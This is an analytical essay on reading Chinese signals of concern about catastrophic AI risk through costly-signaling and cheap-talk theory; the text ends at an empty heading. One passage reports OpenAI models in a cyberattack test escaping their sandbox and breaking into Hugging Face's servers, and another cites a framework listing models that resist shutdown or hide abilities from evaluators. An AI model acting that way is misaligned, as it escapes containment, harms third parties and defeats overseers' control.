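# Costly and Cheap Signals of Chinese Concern about Catastrophic AI Risk

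## The question and the Chinese bodies whose acts are read

China and the United States are the two main builders of advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023 China's top leader, Xi Jinping, has said that AI must always remain under human control. Since 2024 Chinese regulators have overseen documents that describe a future AI system acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. Foreign governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether these statements express a real fear of disaster, serve diplomacy, or reflect a fear of something else, such as political speech that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) cannot filter.

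The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody outside the top of the Party can observe what its leaders believe. The Politburo, the small group of officials who run the Party, publishes short summaries of its meetings but no transcripts. Even specialists have to infer what the leaders think. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy full time at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, yet in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* he attributes a fear of mass unemployment to senior officials only "as best as we can tell".

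Beijing also gains if others think it responsible. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a university institute for international security in Beijing, presents China as a country that "has repeatedly demonstrated that it is open to international dialogue" on AI safety. Even a government with no fear of AI would have reason to encourage that view. Harsh official statements are also a poor guide to how concerned Beijing is. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development and, in the same essay, for tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". But Zhuang (2026) observes in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that the official pushback was overwhelmingly about how Amodei had treated China and only lightly about slowing down. So outsiders have to interpret Beijing's acts by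 asking which ones would have required an unconcerned government to give up more than it was willing to.

The answer matters to the American debate over whether to slow AI development. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. That last claim is about the Chinese leadership, and informed people interpret the same evidence about it in opposite ways. When seventeen Chinese AI companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024, Scott Singer, a colleague of Sheehan's, saw a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, found that ten of the seventeen had also helped draft a state standard that puts the regime's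 political security first, and thought the companies probably meant "safety" in that sense.

### What anquan covers

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. This includes a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, even though the chatbot only did what its user asked.

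Loss of control is a narrower term for cases in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. A small instance occurred in July 2026, which Zhong (2026) described in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI possibly losing control?") on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a flaw, got onto the internet, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. This was a failure of containment but not a catastrophe, which would require that people lose control permanently or that a great many die.

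Chinese officials discuss these risks using the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, warns that this ambiguity blurs extreme risks together with much broader concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest guidance from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, lists models that refuse to shut down or hide their abilities from evaluators as *anquan* risks. It also lists leaks of personal data, training data that lead a model to produce illegal information, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. A news report that Beijing has tightened AI *anquan* could refer to any of these.

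Content control is the sense with the most legal force. Under the standard that Colville examined, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released in 2025, developers must guard against 31 main risks, and violations of "core socialist values" are listed first. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A model could pass all of these tests and still help someone make a pathogen.

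Ordinary national security concerns are a separate category. When the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI *anquan* in September 2026, he was worried that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A government can have that worry without believing that AI threatens humanity.

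Regime security, meaning the Party's hold on power, is the hardest sense to separate out. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. That need could lead only to censorship, but a party that wants authority over everything in the country also has its own reason to fear an AI that no one can control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, list among the Party's fears the risk that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. Concern about regime security and concern about catastrophic risk can therefore produce the same policy, and an outsider who sees only the policy can't tell which concern produced it.

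Context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Party's Central Committee sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause came in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, while a separate section mentioned generated content. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders probably had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship. He could not say which threats. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, and a later article in the *People's Daily* mentioned the safety and controllability of large models.

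The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, can refer to very different problems. In the first version of the framework, from 2024, it covered an AI that seeks power for itself. In guidelines on AI agents from May 2026, the CAC and other agencies listed "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. There it could mean only that an AI office assistant carries out the wrong task.

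### Who acts for China, and whom each can bind

Within a few days in mid-September 2026, the Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings, the Minister of State Security described American models as a danger to China, and TC260 published a framework that called for studying shared norms for catastrophic AI risk. China can appear to hold very different views depending on which of the three is quoted, so it matters which body was speaking and whom it can command.

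| Body | What it is | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the Politburo | The Party's top leadership; Xi is also president and commands the military | Every other body here, though often in terms so general that others must fill them in |
| State Council | The cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang | Ministries, provinces and firms, through regulations |
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | The main regulator of the internet, data and AI | Firms that offer AI models to the Chinese public, which must first file them with the CAC |
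| TC260 | A standards committee that works under the CAC | Nobody directly; regulators can turn its standards into requirements |
| Foreign Ministry | China's voice abroad and its negotiator | No developer and no soldier |
| Ministry of State Security | The civilian intelligence service | The people and firms it investigates; it does not write the general rules for AI |
| People's Liberation Army | The armed forces, under the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs | Its own units and weapons programmes |
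| State-linked institutes | Universities, state-backed laboratories and their networks | Nobody |
| Private firms | Developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu | Themselves, if they keep their word |

The gap between the officials who speak for China and those who give orders is widest in military affairs. In September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative at the United Nations, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously. Sun is a diplomat, and the army does not answer to the Foreign Ministry, since their chains of command meet only at Xi.

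Much of the evidence that outsiders cite comes from the CAC and TC260. According to Xinhua's short official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 prepared the new framework under the CAC's guidance, together with specialist agencies, research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer describe the preparation of the previous version, from 2025, in much the same way, with Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. That version was not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expected it to matter because China tends to turn guidance into binding technical standards much faster than the United States does, and TC260 had already done so with rules on labelling AI-generated content. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC did not rush to issue new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and has maintained its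 influence through TC260's yearly updates.

Sheehan and Singer also asked whether TC260 wrote the 2025 framework for foreigners, as part of China's diplomacy, or for Chinese ministries and developers, in which case it more likely reflected what officials think. The committee had published an English translation and referred to Xi's international initiative on AI governance, which suggests a foreign audience. But it released the text during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the audience was mainly domestic. That makes the framework fair evidence of what China's expert community thinks and what its regulator will sponsor. It leaves open how far the Politburo shares those views, and in the 2026 version TC260 still names promoting AI innovation as the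 first priority.

Institutes with official backing can be much less than arms of the state. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include a former vice foreign minister and several of the country's best-known AI scientists. In its first months, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it had no staff or budget of its own and its tie to the government was ambiguous, though an official from the state planning agency had confirmed its official backing. CnAISDA is mainly a platform for talking to foreigners, although many observers had expected the Third Plenum's call for oversight to produce a body that tests models at home.

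### A professor's warning and a Politburo decision

In 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, co-wrote a paper warning that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. He would probably have signed it whether or not the Politburo shared his fear, so the paper is good evidence of what he thinks but only indirect evidence of what the leadership thinks. It could bear on the leadership's views in two ways.

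Sheehan points out that academics in China fill the government's advisory bodies and are often closer to policy than their American peers; Gao Wen, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risk, has lectured the Politburo on AI. Geopolitechs, however, finds that much of the academic debate seems to have limited influence on policymaking. Both may be right, since leaders can listen to scientists without following their advice.

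The other route is permission. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent". Where the state controls the press, a warning in print shows at least that an editor thought the subject safe. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a scientist who heads an AI safety institute. Publication there is stronger evidence of official tolerance than a remark at a conference. But tolerance falls short of conviction, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a hopeful list from the American research institute MIRI, includes academics' remarks that establish only tolerance.

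Politburo decisions are made by the leaders themselves. Ministries have to respond to them, and officials who ignore them risk their careers. The same statement therefore carries more weight when it comes from a higher body. In 2021 an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote that AI should always be under human control, but this was soft guidance from advisers. Two years later Xi put almost the same sentence into his Global AI Governance Initiative, which made it the position of the Party's leadership. However, statements from the top are vaguer than those of a professor, who can say exactly what he fears. Readers of the Third Plenum's decision had to infer the threat from the position of a clause.

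### Concern, action and compliance

People who ask whether China is "serious" about AI risk often have three questions in mind at once, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether the leaders give catastrophic risk real weight. The second is whether they would act to reduce the risk, for instance by holding back a Chinese developer, even if that meant slower growth or losing ground to the United States. The third is whether they would keep an agreement if they could gain by secretly breaking it.

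Leaders can be concerned and still not act. Chinese policy advisers often quote a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and a government that fears both an AI disaster and American dominance might race to develop AI anyway. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, and officials who believe that could take the risk seriously without seeing a need for drastic measures.

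A government body can also act without being concerned about catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Rules that require developers to test their models before release may be intended to control content, even if the same tests later prove useful against graver risks.

Whether a government complies with an AI pact depends on things that have little to do with its belief in catastrophic risk. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Under such a pact, even a government that cared nothing about AI catastrophe might keep its promises, because the other side would catch it cheating and retaliate. Fear of catastrophe might also fail to prevent cheating, if a truly frightened government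 suspected that its rival had already cheated and thought a world under the rival's AI more dangerous than the race.

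## How a costly signal separates concerned from unconcerned governments

A foreign government trying to tell whether China's leaders fear an AI catastrophe is in much the same position as an employer reading job applications. The employer can't see how good an applicant will be at the job, and every applicant claims to be good. In the 1970s economists worked out what an employer can still learn from applicants' actions, and political scientists later applied the reasoning to states.

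In the signaling literature, a signal is an act or statement from which an observer infers something that the sender knows and the observer does not. This hidden trait is called the sender's type, which here is whether the Chinese leadership is seriously concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Using only two types, concerned and unconcerned, is a simplification because Politburo members may well differ, but it is enough to show how the inference works. A signal separates the types when only one of them would send it and pools them when both would.

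### Why the price has to differ between the types

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) gives the standard example of a costly signal. Some workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others produce 2. Schooling doesn't make them more productive, but the more productive workers find it easier, so an amount of schooling y costs them y/2 in money and effort and costs the other workers y. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and a wage of 1 to everyone else.

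A less productive worker gets 2 − y* with the schooling and 1 without it, so skipping it is better whenever y* is above 1. A productive worker gets 2 − y*/2 with the schooling, which is more than 1 whenever y* is below 2. If the employer sets the required schooling, y*, between 1 and 2, only productive workers will get it, so the employer can identify them by their diplomas.

A diploma distinguishes able workers from less able ones only because schooling is less costly for the able. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and employers could learn nothing about ability from a diploma, however expensive it was. Likewise, an expensive government action is evidence of concern only if it would cost an unconcerned government more.

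Spence also described ways the sorting can fail, and they have counterparts in diplomacy. Everyone may get a diploma because employers assume the worst of anyone without one. The diploma then remains a requirement but conveys no information, much like a declaration that nearly every country signs because staying out would look bad. Schooling may also be available only in large increments. If workers can choose only one unit or three, one is too little to distinguish productive workers, and three cost them more than they gain. Governments often face a similar gap between hosting a workshop, which almost any of them would do, and halting AI development, which almost none would. Finally, schooling may be so useful in itself that everyone invests heavily in it, in which case it may stop working as a signal.

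In Spence's market, the employer eventually finds out how productive each new worker is and corrects any mistaken belief about diplomas. But nobody can check afterwards what the Politburo really thought, so outsiders could misread Chinese actions in the same way for decades.

Spence also borrowed a distinction between signals and indices from the political scientist Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Spence defined signals as traits the sender can change, such as education, and indices as traits the sender can't change at will, such as age. For a government, the nearest thing to an index is conduct it has no reason to adjust for a foreign audience, such as an internal order it never expected foreigners to read. Outsiders rarely see such orders from Beijing and mostly see signals instead.

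### Four ways of paying for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A state can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which takes money whether or not a war follows. Or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that costs nothing now but would create an audience cost if broken, meaning the political damage a leader suffers for going back on the commitment.

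In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon noted that the logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case, and part of the reason may be that real signals combine the two kinds. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation sinks costs and also ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning. In a model that allows for both effects, a government may rationally bluff.

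*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes sunk costs from tied hands in two ways: when the sender bears the cost, and whether it depends on what the sender does later. Combining these distinctions gives four mechanisms, including two that Quek added: instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs fall in the future whatever the sender does. Reducible costs fall at once, but the sender can partly recover them by keeping its word. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives examples of all four in AI policy.

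| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Military example | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens later | Building a nuclear base abroad | Large investments in facilities for testing AI; licensing and registration of algorithms |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks the commitment | A public threat that a leader would look weak for dropping | Public commitments to test models; votes in multilateral bodies |
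| Instalment cost | Later, whatever happens | Running the base year after year | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now, with some of it recovered if the sender follows through | Bomb shelters, which make a war less costly if it comes | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Instalments can add up to more than the initial outlay. Quek estimates that the special infrastructure for American nuclear weapons at existing European airbases cost $384 million in total, while running one such base costs about $260 million a year. But a sender can often stop paying. A government that opens an office to verify AI systems, for example, can close it after the next change of minister. Quek observes that instalments of this kind may need to be backed by a commitment that ties the sender's hands.

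Quek used reducible costs to explain Jervis's puzzle of why governments so often send cheap signals that a sensible adversary should discount. Several of President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961, for example, were cheap and did little for America's military position. In the Cuban missile crisis a year later, Kennedy moved the families of American personnel out of the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. Both steps reduced the costs of a war to the United States without making an American victory more likely, so they were worth more to a president who was ready to fight than to one who was bluffing. The hospital report was among the key intelligence that reached Khrushchev just before he proposed a settlement.

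Investment in interpretable models might work in a similar way, since it is most useful to a government that expects to need them. But CSET's examples show only who could bear the cost of a signal and when. They don't show that a concerned government would find that cost easier to bear, and for some of the examples this is doubtful. A testing centre is also useful to a government that merely wants reliable products, and China's existing rules on registering AI models serve censorship as well.

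### Why reassurance is harder than threat

Most theory about costly signals was developed to explain threats. A government that says it fears an AI catastrophe is instead trying to convince other governments that it shares an interest with them. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) calls this reassurance and argues that it is systematically harder than convincing an opponent that one is willing to fight.

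The main reason is that honest senders usually lose something too. A government that means to fight can threaten war publicly without fear of humiliation, since only a bluffer might have to back down. Even the troops it moves to the border are useful if war comes. Reassurance is rarely this easy for an honest sender. Yoder reviewed the signals that scholars have proposed, including cuts in forces, arms control agreements, purely defensive weapons and support for international institutions. Most of them also harm a well-meaning state, often by leaving it weaker against third parties or the state it wants to reassure. A Chinese government that was terrified of AI and held back its own developers would give up growth and lose ground to the United States, just as an unconcerned one would.

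Honest governments may therefore send only weak signals, or none, and dishonest governments can afford to copy weak signals.

Tying hands may not work well for promises of restraint, because people who punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not mind when the leader breaks such a promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which assurances created weaker audience costs than threats did, or none. In China the Party also controls the newspapers that would report the broken promise, although Quek points to research suggesting that authoritarian leaders face audience costs too. Even for threats, the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek quotes, found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of the dozen great-power crises he studied.

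Yoder adds that a rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak and to change course once it is strong. American observers knew this in the early 2000s, so China's cooperation with American-led institutions did little to reassure them. In AI, if China trails the United States, it would gain from an American slowdown whether or not Beijing worries about catastrophe.

Observers also often can't tell which issue a state's behaviour is about. China's push for control of the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, shipping or national identity, and only some of these matter much to Washington. AI policy presents the same problem because *anquan* has several meanings. If foreigners mistake a censorship rule for a safeguard against catastrophe, Beijing has no reason to correct them.

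Trustworthy states can still reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation, as the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a version of Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect on one issue and then on another, and the stakes can be smaller in the first round. A state that cooperates while the other defects loses 1, and if both defect they get nothing. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other's cooperation, while for a hostile state these two payoffs are reversed.

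Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other is benign. With these payoffs, first-round cooperation distinguishes benign states from hostile ones if the first-round stakes are between 0.40 and about 0.67 of the second-round stakes. Below that range, a hostile state does better by cooperating at first to win trust and then cheating in the second round, when the stakes are larger. Above it, even a benign state is too afraid of exploitation to cooperate in the first round. With less trust, the range is lower and narrower. If each state thinks the chance is one in ten, the range is 0.20 to 0.25.

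The same reasoning suggests that foreigners would probably learn little from demanding that Beijing stop developing advanced AI, since even a concerned government might refuse. They would also learn little from inviting it to a workshop, since an unconcerned government would accept too. They would learn more from requests with stakes somewhere in between.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a case in which even large sunk costs fail to reveal a government's intentions. They asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive America would gain more from its rivals' trust than a restrained America would, because it could dominate them once it had the technology. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained America would accept. Similarly, if a Chinese signal could persuade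 Washington to slow down, a Chinese government that intended to race ahead might gain the most from sending it.

Patell and Guest also point out that a government's type can change, as new leaders arrive or old ones change their minds. A signal may be accurate when a government sends it and still be a poor guide to what that government will do five years later.

### The separating condition

Let B be what a government gains if others believe it is concerned. This could include goodwill, looser export controls or a rival that slows down. The net cost of an act is its gross cost minus whatever the act is worth to the government for its own sake. A government acts if the net cost is no more than B, so an act separates the types when

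net cost to the concerned type ≤ B < net cost to the unconcerned type.

As an invented example, suppose B is 5 and Beijing could order its developers to hold back a dangerous model at a gross cost of 8. The order would also make a catastrophe less likely, which is worth 4 to a concerned government and only 1 to an unconcerned one, so their net costs are 4 and 7. Only the concerned government gives the order, because its net cost is less than B.

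Now suppose the order also helps the censors, which is worth 3 to either type. The net costs fall to 1 and 4, both below 5, so both types give the order. Although its gross cost is still 8, observers can no longer infer anything about concern from it.

| | Concerned government | Unconcerned government |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | 8 | 8 |
| Safety benefit | 4 | 1 |
| Net cost | 4 | 7 |
| Gain or loss from acting when B is 5 | +1 | −2 |
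| Net cost with a second motive worth 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gain or loss from acting with the second motive | +4 | +1 |

This is the second-motive problem, and in the example a second motive worth only 2 would cause it. Without a second motive, an act separates the types if its gross cost is above 6 and no higher than 9. With the censorship motive, the range moves to above 9 and no higher than 12. An observer who knows about the censorship motive can therefore still tell the types apart, but only from a costlier act. The range is 3 wide in both cases because the two types differ by 3 in how much they value the safety benefit, and no cost would separate them if they valued it equally.

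The result also depends on B. If B were 3, neither type would act in the original example, so a concerned government would look exactly like an unconcerned one. If B were 5 for the concerned type but 7 for the unconcerned type, as Patell and Guest's argument suggests it might be, both would act.

The example holds B fixed, but observers who noticed the censorship motive would give less credit for the order, and B would shrink. Some unconcerned governments would then no longer give the order, so it would regain some of its value as evidence of concern. But if the censorship motive were worth 7 or more, an unconcerned government would give the order even if observers gave it no credit.

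### How far an act should move an estimate

Real governments don't sort themselves this neatly. Spence noted that random variation in costs would stop employers from distinguishing perfectly between workers, and Chinese decisions also depend on factional politics, accidents and timing. So an observer has to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable an act is from a concerned government as from an unconcerned one.

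The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an observer starts by thinking there is a 40% chance that the Chinese leadership is seriously concerned. Out of 100 possible governments, 40 would then be concerned and 60 would not.

A statement that AI must remain under human control is easy to make. Suppose a concerned government would make it with probability 0.90 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.75. Then 36 of the 40 concerned governments make the statement, and so do 45 of the 60 unconcerned ones. Of the 81 that make it, 36 are concerned, so hearing the statement raises the estimated probability of concern from 0.40 to about 0.44.

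A costly signal that a government has no other reason to send is much rarer. Suppose a concerned government sends it with probability 0.30 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.03. On average, 12 of the 40 concerned governments and 1.8 of the 60 unconcerned ones then send it. Seeing the signal raises the estimated probability that a government is concerned to about 0.87.

| What the observer sees | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 0.40 |
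|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| The costly act | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.87 |
| No costly act | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| A costly act that also serves censorship | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.43 |

Not seeing the act lowers the estimate only to about 0.32, because most concerned governments wouldn't have acted either, as one would expect if reassurance requires a large sacrifice even from honest senders. The argument that China can't be worried because it has never made a large sacrifice for AI safety therefore rests on fairly weak evidence. The last line of the table shows the second-motive problem again, since a costly act that both types are likely to take moves the estimate slightly less than the statement does.

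Once Xi has set a line, officials repeat it because he set it, so five statements of this kind raise the estimate little more than one does. If the five were independent, they would raise it to about 0.62.

Observers with different initial estimates of whether a government is concerned can also reasonably still disagree after seeing the same act. Someone who initially put the probability of concern at 0.10 would raise it to only about 0.53 after seeing the costly act.

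### The five tests

Five questions follow from the theory, and each Chinese act discussed below faces all of them.

1. What does the act cost? If the net cost to an unconcerned government is less than it would gain from looking concerned, it has every reason to act too.
2. Does the cost differ by type? A price that hurts both types equally can't separate them. What matters is whether fear of a catastrophe would make the price easier to bear.
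3. What other motives explain the act? Censorship, industrial policy, military advantage and diplomatic standing can each cover part of the cost, and enough of them together can cover all of it.
4. Can outsiders check it? If foreigners can't tell whether Beijing has carried out an order, an unconcerned government can announce the order and save itself the expense.
5. How easily can the government reverse it? A rule that Beijing could quietly drop next year costs less than it appears to, and reveals little about how Beijing would behave once it was stronger or had new leaders.

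The answers can't be summed into a score, because an act could be expensive, easy to check and hard to reverse, yet still not help distinguish concerned governments from unconcerned ones if both had the same reasons to take it.

All five tests assume that an outsider can estimate what an act costs Beijing, which is open to doubt. Receivers disagree even about the same signals. In a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected members' judgements of resolve. But how credible members found the signals varied with their outlook on foreign policy, not with their military or political experience. CSET adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments and from companies in other countries.

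Yoder and Haynes distinguish objective from subjective credibility, which answers part of the objection. A signal is objectively credible if benign senders are more likely to send it than hostile ones, and subjectively credible if the people who receive it change their minds. A hawkish senator in Washington who dismisses every Chinese act as a trick affects only subjective credibility. Whether an act is good evidence depends on what a concerned and an unconcerned government in Beijing would each have done.

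The rest of the objection stands, because an analyst still has to estimate Beijing's costs and may get them wrong. An American might see foreign inspectors in a data centre as a normal part of arms control, while a secretive Party could find them very costly whether or not it feared AI. In the worked example without a second motive, an analyst who put the gross cost at 8 when it was really 6 would take the order as proof of concern, although both types would have given it. If the true cost were 10, neither type would have given the order, so an analyst who was sure of that figure and then saw the order would have to conclude that Beijing had some other motive or that B was larger than it looked. It is sensible to try both a low and a high estimate of how costly Chinese officials would consider each act, and to put little weight on any conclusion that holds under only one of them.

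## When cheap statements still carry information

Much of the evidence about Beijing's view of AI risk is cheap talk, meaning statements that a government can make and go back on without penalty. Such statements can still carry information, even though an unconcerned government could make all of them. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) imagines an employer who is hiring a well-paid pilot and a badly paid flight steward and can't check how many hours anyone has flown. An applicant who has never flown still has good reason not to ask for the pilot's job, because a crash would hurt the applicant as well as the airline. This shared interest in avoiding a crash lets the employer learn something from an unverified claim.

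Game theorists call a message "costless" if sending it is free, even if the listener's response harms the sender. Trager (2016) illustrates this with money in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*. A message that costs $100 to send is a costly signal, while a free message that leads the listener to take $100 from the sender is costless, although the sender has just as much reason to hesitate. The consequences of a costless statement can therefore keep the speaker honest.

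### High, low and nothing finer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The sender divides the possible values into ranges and reports only which range contains the true value. As their interests diverge, the sender uses fewer ranges and the message becomes vaguer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Beijing privately rates the danger from advanced AI on a scale from 0 to 1, and Washington thinks every value is equally likely. Washington wants to slow its own developers by an amount equal to Beijing's rating, because a more worried Beijing is more likely to slow down too. Beijing wants Washington to slow down by 0.1 more than that, to give China time to catch up. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between how much Washington slows down and how much that side wanted it to.

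If Washington believed exact reports of the danger, a government that rated the danger at 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the slowdown it wanted. Washington would expect this, so it would not believe exact figures.

Two words can work, with "low" for ratings below 0.3 and "high" for ratings above it. Washington responds to each word with the average of its range, slowing down by 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". At a rating of exactly 0.3, Beijing wants a slowdown of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. At 0.2 it wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does better by honestly saying "low". At any rating above 0.3, it does better by saying "high".

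Adding the word "medium" would make honesty impossible. The equation for this case in Wolitzky's *Cheap Talk* (2024) implies that each range must be 0.4 wider than the one below it, which is four times the extra slowdown that Beijing wants. Three ranges would need a scale at least 1.2 long, but this one has a length of 1.

| Extra slowdown Beijing wants | Most messages that can be honest | Where the scale divides |
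|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | Nowhere |

"High" covers more than twice as much of the scale as "low", so a government with a motive to exaggerate is more precise when it calls a danger "low".

All of this depends on Beijing wanting a bigger American slowdown when it thinks AI is more dangerous. If it wanted America to slow down as much as possible whatever it believed, it would always say "high", and Washington would learn nothing. Americans who dismiss all Chinese warnings are in effect assuming this. Shared interests make honest communication possible but don't guarantee it. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" outcome, in which listeners ignore the messages and speakers therefore have no reason to choose them carefully.

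A speaker who wants the same thing whatever the truth is can still sometimes make an informative comparison. In an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, described by Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and cares only about making a sale. The buyer has no reason to believe general praise but can believe the seller about which good is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, Beijing might credibly reveal whether it worries more about engineered pathogens or about loss of control, even if nobody could trust its claim to be worried at all. But this works only if Beijing gains equally from either answer, because otherwise it would name whichever fear earned it more credit abroad.

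### Reputation, demands and private talks

A government that will need others to believe it later has a reason not to lie now. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, modelled diplomacy as cheap talk between states that meet repeatedly in different disputes. In the model, a state caught bluffing has more trouble communicating for a while, so it is less likely to get what it wants. States still bluff in the model when an issue is worth the risk of exposure but not worth a war.

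Reputation adds little credibility to statements of fear, because nobody can prove that the Politburo isn't worried. It adds more to claims that can be checked. If Beijing announced that a particular developer had stopped work on a certain model, the model's release six months later would expose the lie.

A statement can also put a relationship at risk. In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had moved no troops and made no public commitment, but Russia then expected it to support Austria-Hungary. Trager argues that such a message is informative because a state that comes to see another as hostile may build arms, look for new allies or strike first. Germany would not have run that risk if it had cared little about Austria-Hungary.

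This mechanism helps more with threats than with reassurance, because a Chinese declaration that pleases everyone puts no relationship at risk. Demands and concessions are more promising. Trager describes models in which a large demand shows seriousness because it lowers the chance of a decent compromise, and in which diplomats show they are serious about one set of issues by admitting they would not fight over another. In talks on AI, for example, Beijing could drop its objections to chip export controls and insist instead on joint limits on the most capable models. It would be trading something an unconcerned government wants for something such a government doesn't care about.

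Other statements work against the speaker's aims outside the negotiation. If Chinese officials said publicly that their country's own models could help terrorists, foreign customers might stop using them. A warning about American models would not carry that risk.

Governments often say the most sensitive things in private. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, found that a private threat can be as compelling as a public one, even though it is less credible, because the other side can back down without political damage at home. A private proposal to slow AI development might have the same advantage, since neither Xi nor an American president would have to yield in public.

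There is some evidence that private statements also persuade more than public ones. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–1963 to study what shaped the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Actions had the most influence, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were noisier. These findings concern only how credible the White House found these signals, but if AI diplomacy is similar, people who can read only Beijing's published statements are missing some of the most useful evidence.

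### Who in China would punish a retreat

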